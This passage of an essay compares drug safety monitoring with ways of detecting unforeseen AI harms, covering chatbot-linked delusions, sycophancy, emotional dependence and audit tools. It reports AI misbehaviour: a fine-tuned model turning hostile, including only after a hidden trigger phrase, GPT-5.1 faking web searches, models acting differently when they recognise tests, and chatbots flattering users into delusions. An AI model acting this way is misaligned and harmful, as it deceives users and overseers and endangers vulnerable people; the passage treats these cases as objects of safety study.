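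Relatives and journalists thus largely filled the role that specialists had played in connecting practolol to its harms. Families could see the change in the person and the hours spent at the screen. Newspapers collected cases from many places, as eye clinics had seen patients from many doctors. But journalists look for striking stories and don't ask how many other people talked to ChatGPT for just as long and stayed well.

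The April update can't explain all the reports, even though they followed soon after it. Some of the people had become ill before the update, and OpenAI withdrew it after a few days. The earlier version that OpenAI restored could still be agreeable enough to encourage a strange idea, especially in a conversation lasting weeks.

### What the clinical evidence can and cannot show

Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco published one of the more detailed case reports in 2025. Their patient, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis, came to believe that she could communicate through a chatbot with her brother, who had died three years earlier. She had depression and attention-deficit disorder, took a stimulant, and had gone without sleep before she fell ill. She recovered with antipsychotic treatment but became ill again about three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic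 and resumed using the chatbot.

Her relapse is much harder to interpret than the rashes that returned when patients took practolol again, because she was also short of sleep and back on the stimulant. Lack of sleep can bring on psychosis without any chatbot, and stimulants sometimes do too. The saved conversations show the chatbot encouraging her belief, but it may have encouraged a delusion that had already begun rather than caused one.

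Østergaard and two colleagues, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, looked for such cases in the records of nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in one Danish region. In a study published in 2026, they searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and read the notes they found. In 38 patients, chatbot use appeared to have had potentially harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Some patients seemed to have benefited, for example by using a chatbot when they were lonely.

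This is better evidence than a collection of press stories, because the researchers knew how many patients they had searched. It still doesn't give a risk, because nobody knows how many of those patients used chatbots. Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about one in 1,400, but if only a tenth of the patients used chatbots, the figure among users would be about one in 140. Cases could also be missed unless staff asked or heard about chatbot use and wrote it down. The British forms for enalapril had failed to reveal a common cough for much the same reason. Since everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, it provides little evidence about whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

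### Half a million people a week?

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a typical week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. About 0.15 per cent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and another 0.15 per cent, possibly including some of the same people, wrote about suicidal plans or intentions. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so those percentages come to about 560,000 people for the first group and 1.2 million for each of the others.

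Unlike the yellow cards, these figures had a denominator, but they don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people with a psychotic illness use ChatGPT as everybody else does, and some will write about their symptoms. Studies in many countries suggest that very roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 800 million people, that would be 200,000 new cases a year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have been talking to ChatGPT shortly beforehand, so a few hundred alarming stories could be coincidence.

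Detection errors matter a great deal when the signs being detected are so rare. Suppose that only 0.02 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else. The measured rate would be 0.07 per cent, and five out of seven flags would be false. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably. The estimates could also be too low, since people with delusions don't always sound unwell.

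To learn whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to compare rates of psychosis between heavier and lighter users who are otherwise similar, or before and after a change to the model. Even then, as with fluoxetine, the heaviest users might already have been at higher risk. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot. In that case, the long conversations would be an early symptom of the illness, though they might still make it worse.

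On current evidence, chatbots appear to have reinforced delusions in some vulnerable people. The published cases can't establish whether chatbots often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, because many of the cases involve an earlier psychiatric illness, drugs or lack of sleep.

### Dependence, and the tests that came later

OpenAI knew about emotional dependence early. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the company noted that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model. In March 2025, its researchers and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week experiment with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

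The experiment gave reasonable grounds for concern about heavy use, but it did not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Although the researchers randomised the voice and the type of conversation, participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. There was also no group without a chatbot.

More evidence of attachment appeared in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. The protests show that some people cared a lot about a particular model, though such attachment is not in itself an illness. OpenAI also faced a milder version of the cardiologists' worry about stopping practolol suddenly.

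In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for approving releases. By October it had added emotional reliance, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard testing for later models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes new tests for emotional reliance, mental health and whether users can talk the model out of its safeguards. The company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update on 3 October had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent.

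Those percentages describe what the model writes, not whether fewer users became deluded or dependent, just as a lower blood pressure reading doesn't show that a patient will live longer. OpenAI also reported that pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was good only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, a harm that had been a research topic in the spring had its own launch tests by the autumn.

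Tests had missed delusions and dependence in the same way as sycophancy. Østergaard had described delusions in print and OpenAI had noticed early signs of dependence, but neither was tested for until after reports of injured people.

Suicide is a different case, because OpenAI was already testing ChatGPT's answers on the subject. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April at 16, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died about two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that version was not involved. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A model might answer a single question about suicide correctly but answer wrongly after hundreds of messages. A test that used only short conversations would miss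 this, much as a short trial would have missed practolol's slow effects.

### Incidents in 2026

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 mostly involved a danger that developers were already testing for. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its training and tightened security. It did so partly because of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and partly because of early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks.

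Cyberattacks had been one of OpenAI's three tracked categories all along, so the company had anticipated this kind of harm, but its monitoring of models during development was incomplete. OpenAI said that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It then required monitoring for all such training and testing of its more capable models.

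OpenAI also promised to revise its framework, citing cyberattacks and control of powerful models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses the same three severe-risk categories. OpenAI's routine tests have grown much faster. For instance, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between AI agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, so hardly anyone would have tested a chatbot for this harm.

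### A surprise in the laboratory

Jan Betley and colleagues got a much less expected result in early 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with programming and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw.

The fine-tuned model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave advice that could badly hurt the person asking. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, because none of the examples contained an instruction to be hostile.

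They came across it by accident. They had been studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training, and one of their models described itself in worrying terms. Betley and colleagues followed this up with comparisons that come close to a controlled trial:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so further training on code was not enough by itself.
- A model also stayed normal if the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.
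- If the insecure examples appeared only when the user's message contained a certain trigger phrase, the model was hostile when it saw the phrase and otherwise seemed fine.

The last result is the most worrying for anyone who designs tests, because if a model is hostile only after a phrase that the tester doesn't know, thousands of questions may reveal nothing. If the hostility doesn't depend on such a phrase and appears in 20 per cent of answers, a tester who asks ten questions has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is 5 per cent, the chance falls to 40 per cent. The tester can raise either chance by asking more questions.

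The cause is much better established here than in any of the cases involving the public, because researchers could make one change at a time and knew exactly how many answers they had collected. Other groups reproduced the effect in other models and with other kinds of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. Researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

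How much the effect matters outside the laboratory is less clear. Betley and colleagues found it less often on a broader set of questions than on the ones they had selected, and many of the answers were more lurid than dangerous. They also had no known injury to explain. Few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of flawed programs, but somebody could do it by mistake with a badly checked set of examples.

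This is the only one of these cases that plausibly belongs to the first of the three ways a harm can escape testing, in which nobody imagined it. There had been a partial warning in 2023, when another group showed that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples were harmless. But the models in that work complied more often with dangerous requests, whereas Betley's model often still refused those and gave hostile answers to harmless questions. A company that had fine-tuned a model to write code would normally have tested its code, and would have had no particular reason to ask it about the future of humanity.

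## How can AI harms that nobody has named be detected?

Before release, developers can look for unnamed harms by letting people or other AI models explore a new model freely, or by replaying real conversations with it. After release, they can search users' conversations for unexpected patterns and collect reports from anyone who thinks an AI system has hurt them. These methods have found a few surprises, mostly mild. But they reveal little about what happens to people after they close the chat window, which a method like prescription-event monitoring would have to record.

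### Exploring a model before release

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. It is often targeted, as when a chemist tries to get a recipe for a nerve agent. In open-ended red teaming, testers have no fixed list of failures and follow up anything that looks odd. The experts who thought GPT-4o's April 2025 update felt slightly off were doing something like this, and they noticed a problem that OpenAI's automated tests had missed. But human testing is slow, and 50 testers each holding 40 conversations a day would need 500 days to reach a million conversations.

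Automated auditing gives most of this work to other models. In 2025 Anthropic released a free tool for it called Petri, which works like this:

1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a description in ordinary language of a situation or behaviour to explore.
2. An auditor model invents a scenario to fit. It plays the user, and it also makes up the results when the model under test tries to use a tool such as an email account.
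3. The model under test responds, and the auditor adapts. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the finished conversation for deception, sycophancy and other qualities.
5. Researchers read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the models worked for fictional companies and came across evidence of wrongdoing, and some tried to report it without being told to. Anthropic had already described this behaviour in a safety report, so this was not a new discovery. But when researchers varied the scenarios, models sometimes tried to report things that were plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. This suggested that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story and not just trying to prevent harm.

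Petri is only partly open-ended, because someone has to choose the seeds. The first set covered sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions, both in the news that spring. In later work with Petri, Anthropic's researchers still began by imagining situations where a failure could plausibly do harm. The auditor improvises from there, so it may find something that its instructions didn't mention. It might well have caught Betley's hostile coding model, since the hostility could have appeared under any seed that led to a general conversation.

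Petri's scores are not rates of harm. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the absolute scores vary with the mix of seeds, although comparisons between models are still informative. The paper adds that the auditor's ability limits what it can find. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the results can also depend on the context researchers give the auditor.

Audits are also short. The experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allowed the auditor 30 turns per conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users drifting towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. An audit of 30 turns could easily miss a change that slow.

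### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested an unreleased model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other models counted the familiar kinds. After the release, the researchers repeated the counts on real traffic to check their forecasts.

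The messages come from users, so nobody has to guess what people will ask. The replayed conversations also look less like tests. A detector model classed at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. This matters because a model, unlike a drug such as practolol, may behave differently when it recognises a test.

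The method would have revealed one new kind of misbehaviour before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". The result is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they tried the method on older releases.

The forecasts predicted the direction of a change better than its size. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replaying predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But Williams and colleagues expected calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and the measured figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the live product.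 Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the old rates would continue.

The method can still miss rare failures. By the formula for cases in a drug trial, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. The method might have caught the sycophantic update if the audit had treated flattery as a fault, but because it regenerates only one reply, it can't show what a flattered user goes on to believe or do.

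Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data, but they are still useful to researchers who would otherwise have nothing.

### Searching conversations after release

Clio, a tool built by Anthropic, groups real conversations so that analysts can see patterns without reading people's chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and uses them to sort the summaries into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a description. Analysts can browse from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of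 narrow ones. To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters that come from very few accounts, and a final check removes any that still contain private information.

Clio correctly categorised 94 per cent of almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49, a price Inman's unit could never have matched with paper forms.

Clio's clearest discovery was a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. In each conversation, an account asked for keywords, which broke no rule by itself, so the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts. Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts. Clio also showed that Anthropic's automatic filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. Both findings were useful, but neither was a new kind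 of harm to users.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems before the 2024 US elections and after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company recognised that it could not anticipate every risk of the new ability. Its staff acted against some accounts and refined their safety measures. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules already banned.

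Of these methods, conversation analysis is the closest to open event recording, because it includes conversations whether or not anyone suspects a problem. But if a user stops sleeping, loses a job or goes into hospital, Clio can show it only if the user tells Claude. Someone who becomes too ill to type drops out of the data. Clio is poor at finding rare harms because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Its summaries can also hide details, as the green forms' dictionary could. If Pierre's patient had asked a chatbot to help her write to her dead brother, a summary might have described this as help with a letter.

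Researchers can also search conversations for patterns they have defined in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 like this. About 76,000, possibly including some of the same conversations, would have a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. These figures don't show how many users were harmed, because they measure only the potential for harm and one troubled person may have dozens of such conversations.

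### Reading what users post in public

Outsiders who can't search a company's logs can still read what its users say elsewhere. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers' program finds recurring themes and raises an alert when a chosen theme becomes significantly more common. It would have done so for therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

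The researchers ran the program after the fact, so its alert wasn't an actual early warning. They chose the therapy theme by hand when they already knew it was important, and a version that had learned its themes from only the earliest posts never produced the alert. More people using a chatbot for therapy also isn't a harm in itself, and about a fifth of the therapy posts described good effects of ChatGPT.

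Still, the method only requires users to think an experience is worth posting about, even if they don't suspect that anything is wrong. The green form similarly depended on what doctors thought worth noting. An alert in October 2024 could have prompted somebody to find out how these users were doing, though it would not have shown that ChatGPT was hurting anyone.

### Waiting for someone to suspect the AI

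AI incident reports, like yellow cards, exist only if somebody blames the product. In Britain, some would be filed as yellow cards, because the medicines regulator wants doctors to use the scheme for suspected problems with medical software, including AI scribes, which write up notes of consultations. According to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, the regulator searched its database and found no reports about scribes. It is hard to believe that scribes have never made a harmful mistake. Doctors probably correct the errors without reporting them, or don't notice them.

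Other reports go to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, says that these databases cover chatbot incidents very unevenly, because governments don't require reports and most people have never heard of the databases. The databases also mostly hold news stories about many different systems, so the entries don't give a detailed picture of any one system, according to Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

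Dai, Raji and colleagues want people to report their experiences with a particular AI system to one organisation, which would look for patterns and act on them. They base the idea on the US system for reporting suspected reactions to vaccines. During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors noticed that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. Analysis of the collected reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men, which would have been very hard to tell from a few cases.

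They also suggest why OpenAI reacted so quickly to the April 2025 update. The flattery affected all kinds of users and was often funny, so people shared examples on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how many had noticed. Stories about delusions appeared on Reddit around the same time, but people treated them as separate cases for longer. Practolol's dry eyes were a private, slow and dull harm, and any one of those qualities makes a harm unlikely to spread in this way.

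Doctors might suspect a chatbot's involvement more often if they asked patients about chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends asking about it routinely when a patient has psychosis for the first time. It also warns that early symptoms may lead to heavy use. The answers could help with individual patients, but to estimate the risk, researchers would also need to ask similar people who had stayed well. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where patients and their families could also report harm. Relatives' reports would be especially valuable because someone with a delusion may not think anything is wrong.

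### Duties to report serious incidents

Lawmakers have made a few kinds of report compulsory. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists which incidents qualify, including deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report these incidents.

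Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Providers must report an incident after establishing that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. A separate article covers serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models.

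These duties will probably lead people to report a larger share of their suspicions, but not make them more likely to suspect the product in the first place. California's list contains harms that legislators could already name, and slowly making thousands of chatbot users delusional would not obviously fit any of them. The European definition is wider because it covers any serious harm to health, but a company can report only what it hears about. The Danish psychiatric staff who mentioned chatbots did so in medical notes, which developers would not normally see.

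*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 reporting systems, mostly American ones for drugs, vehicles, aircraft and computer security. It recommends compulsory reports for a small set of clearly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for everything else, because broad duties can overwhelm officials with poor reports. The large number of yellow cards about benoxaprofen's well-known sunlight reaction supports this argument. But a short list of severe events covers only harms that someone has already named. Reports of practolol's early eye complaints would have been voluntary, and doctors hardly ever reported those complaints.

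### What an event-monitoring study would need

To learn about harms that users don't connect with AI, researchers would have to follow known users and record what happens to them, whatever the cause. Several authors have proposed something close to this. Stein and Dunlop made a general case for monitoring AI after release in *Safe beyond sale* (2024). They and Jamie Bernardi argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments should link data on how people use AI with data on incidents and effects on society. They pointed to the US drug regulator, which links individual doctors' observations to effects across the population.

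*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) also adapts drug monitoring to AI. It proposes separate baselines for different age groups, because longer sessions might be healthy in adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents. An average over all users could hide the difference.

Hospitals are probably the easiest place to begin, because they know who their patients are and often what happened to them. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, which records what a medical model received, what it produced and what the outcome was. A deployment in New York has about 2.9 million records, which show, for example, that in severe weather more patients missed appointments and the model's predictions became less accurate. Finding this did not require anyone to suspect the model first. But recording the outcome linked to each prediction captures much less than the green form, which doctors used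 to report any new diagnosis.

This kind of monitoring is still uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release.

For a consumer chatbot, a study might go like this:

1. The developer draws a random sample of people opening new accounts and invites them to take part. Starting with long-standing users would repeat the mistake that Inman's unit made with Indocid.
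2. Those who agree let an independent research unit link their use of the chatbot to their health records. They also name a friend or relative whom the unit may contact.
3. Every few months, the unit asks both people about any changes in the user's health, sleep, work, money or relationships. The questions don't mention AI.
4. The unit collects new diagnoses, hospital stays and deaths from the records.
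5. Analysts compare the rate of every event with the rate in a comparison group, and look for unusual combinations of events in the same person.

The comparison group is the hardest part to arrange. So many people use chatbots that those who avoid them may be unusual in age, work and much else. Users of an older version would often be a better comparison. Developers could run an A/B test of both versions for six months and compare users' sleep and hospital stays as well as their ratings. This would be a randomised trial, which Inman never had, but it would show only whether the new version was worse than the old. To study chatbots in general, researchers could offer a random half of heavy users help to cut down and see whether that group did better.

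How many people would it take? Suppose that a new version doubles the usual rate of new psychotic disorders, about 25 per 100,000 people a year. The formula for z can be turned round to give the number needed in each group:

n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p is their average. The 2.8 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of passing the usual threshold of about 2. For psychosis, n is about 94,000. If the new version instead raised the share of users with serious sleep problems from 10 to 12 per cent, about 3,800 people in each group would be enough. A study of 10,000 users, about the size of Inman's typical group, could therefore find a common harm but would almost certainly miss a doubling of psychosis.

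Even the larger study would need only about one in 4,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Getting their consent might be harder than finding them, because chat logs and medical records are very private. Those who agree to share them may also differ from those who refuse. For example, someone who has begun to believe that a foreign agency is watching through the chatbot is unlikely to sign up. Inviting people when they open an account would help, but some would still withdraw as they became ill, so the unit would need to count withdrawals as possible warning signs.

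Different parties would also hold the data. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) expresses hope that monitoring will eventually cover health outcomes, but notes that separate stores of data may make this difficult. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes requiring evaluators to be financially independent.

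### Where AI differs from a drug

ICI sold the same molecule in 1975 as in 1970, but AI products change all the time. This is the main reason *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against taking the comparison with drugs too far. If a harm took as long to appear as practolol's often did, a user would have talked to several versions by then. Researchers would need a dated record of every version, and might still be unable to tell which one was responsible. But doctors could tell that practolol damaged people's eyes without knowing how, and researchers should likewise be able to tell that an AI product caused a harm without knowing how.

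The dose is also hard to define. About 40 per cent of the December 2025 sample of Claude conversations were about software development, where the researchers found little sign of the patterns that worried them. An hour spent fixing a program is a different exposure from an hour spent discussing a dead relative. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since doctors sometimes prescribe them for unapproved purposes. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody can track unapproved uses of medical language models.

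AI can also harm people who never use it. An AI scribe's mistake affects the patient, and a faulty lending program affects the applicant. A study that followed only the doctors or the bank staff would miss these harms, the same gap as with thalidomide. Researchers could sometimes follow the affected people instead, for example by comparing patients at clinics that use AI scribes with patients at clinics that don't. Following people who see a fake video would be much harder, because nobody has a list of them.

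In other ways, AI should be easier to monitor than practolol was. The developer of a hosted chatbot has logs of who used which version, when and for how long, whereas the pricing authority knew only that a patient had received a prescription. The developer can also withdraw a version everywhere within about a day. At least one patient was still receiving practolol a year after it was withdrawn from general sale.

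Briefly withdrawing a model can also provide evidence. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and soon restored it, the company unintentionally repeated, on a huge scale, the test that five Danish patients had volunteered for. If a study had already been recording users' sleep and mood, researchers could have checked whether either improved without the model and worsened when it returned. They would have had to account for users' distress at losing it.

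These advantages mostly disappear with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stein and colleagues point out that if people run such models on their own machines, nobody can easily collect usage data on a large scale. The developer also can't take back the copies.

### Harms too large to learn from

The strongest objection to monitoring is that it detects a harm only after people have been injured. A scheme like Inman's is meant to keep the number of injured patients small by detecting the harm early, but it can't prevent the first injuries. That is defensible when the harm is sore eyes, but unacceptable if the first case might be an epidemic that somebody started with an AI system's help.

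For harms of that kind, people have looked to the other half of drug regulation, approval before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what those who oversee foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend, could learn from the US drug regulator. The AI Now Institute (2024) responded to such ideas by arguing that drug-style approval best suits particular applications. With a foundation model, it may be impossible to identify every harm in advance. This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but it doesn't make waiting for a catastrophe any safer.

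Monitoring can detect some failures that are too rare to find in testing. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, in a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. Replaying a million conversations before release would probably miss it, but after a full release it would happen about ten times a day. If each failure injures one person and somebody notices, the developer could learn about it on the first day, after several injuries. If the developer first released the new version to only 1 per cent of users, the failure would happen about once every ten days, and the developer could stop the release after one or two cases.

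But if a single failure could kill thousands of people, even 1 per cent of users is too many. A staged release is also little help with slow harms. It would have had to last well over a year to reveal practolol's usual effects, and few AI developers would hold back a new model for that long. Before giving anyone outside access, developers need to run targeted tests for any catastrophe they can name. Staged release suits harms that are quick and visible, but slow harms that are easy to mistake for something else need long-term event monitoring.

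None of this deals properly with a catastrophe that nobody has named. Developers can limit the damage a model could do by restricting its access to other computer systems, even if they don't know what might go wrong. They can also look for smaller signs of the same problem, as Skegg and Doll suggested for drugs. Gailmard and colleagues want AI reporting to include near misses as well as injuries. But a company may not want to admit that its model almost caused a disaster. In American aviation, people who report safety incidents get some protection from lawsuits and from penalties such as losing their licence. AI developers would probably need similar protection before they reported many near misses.
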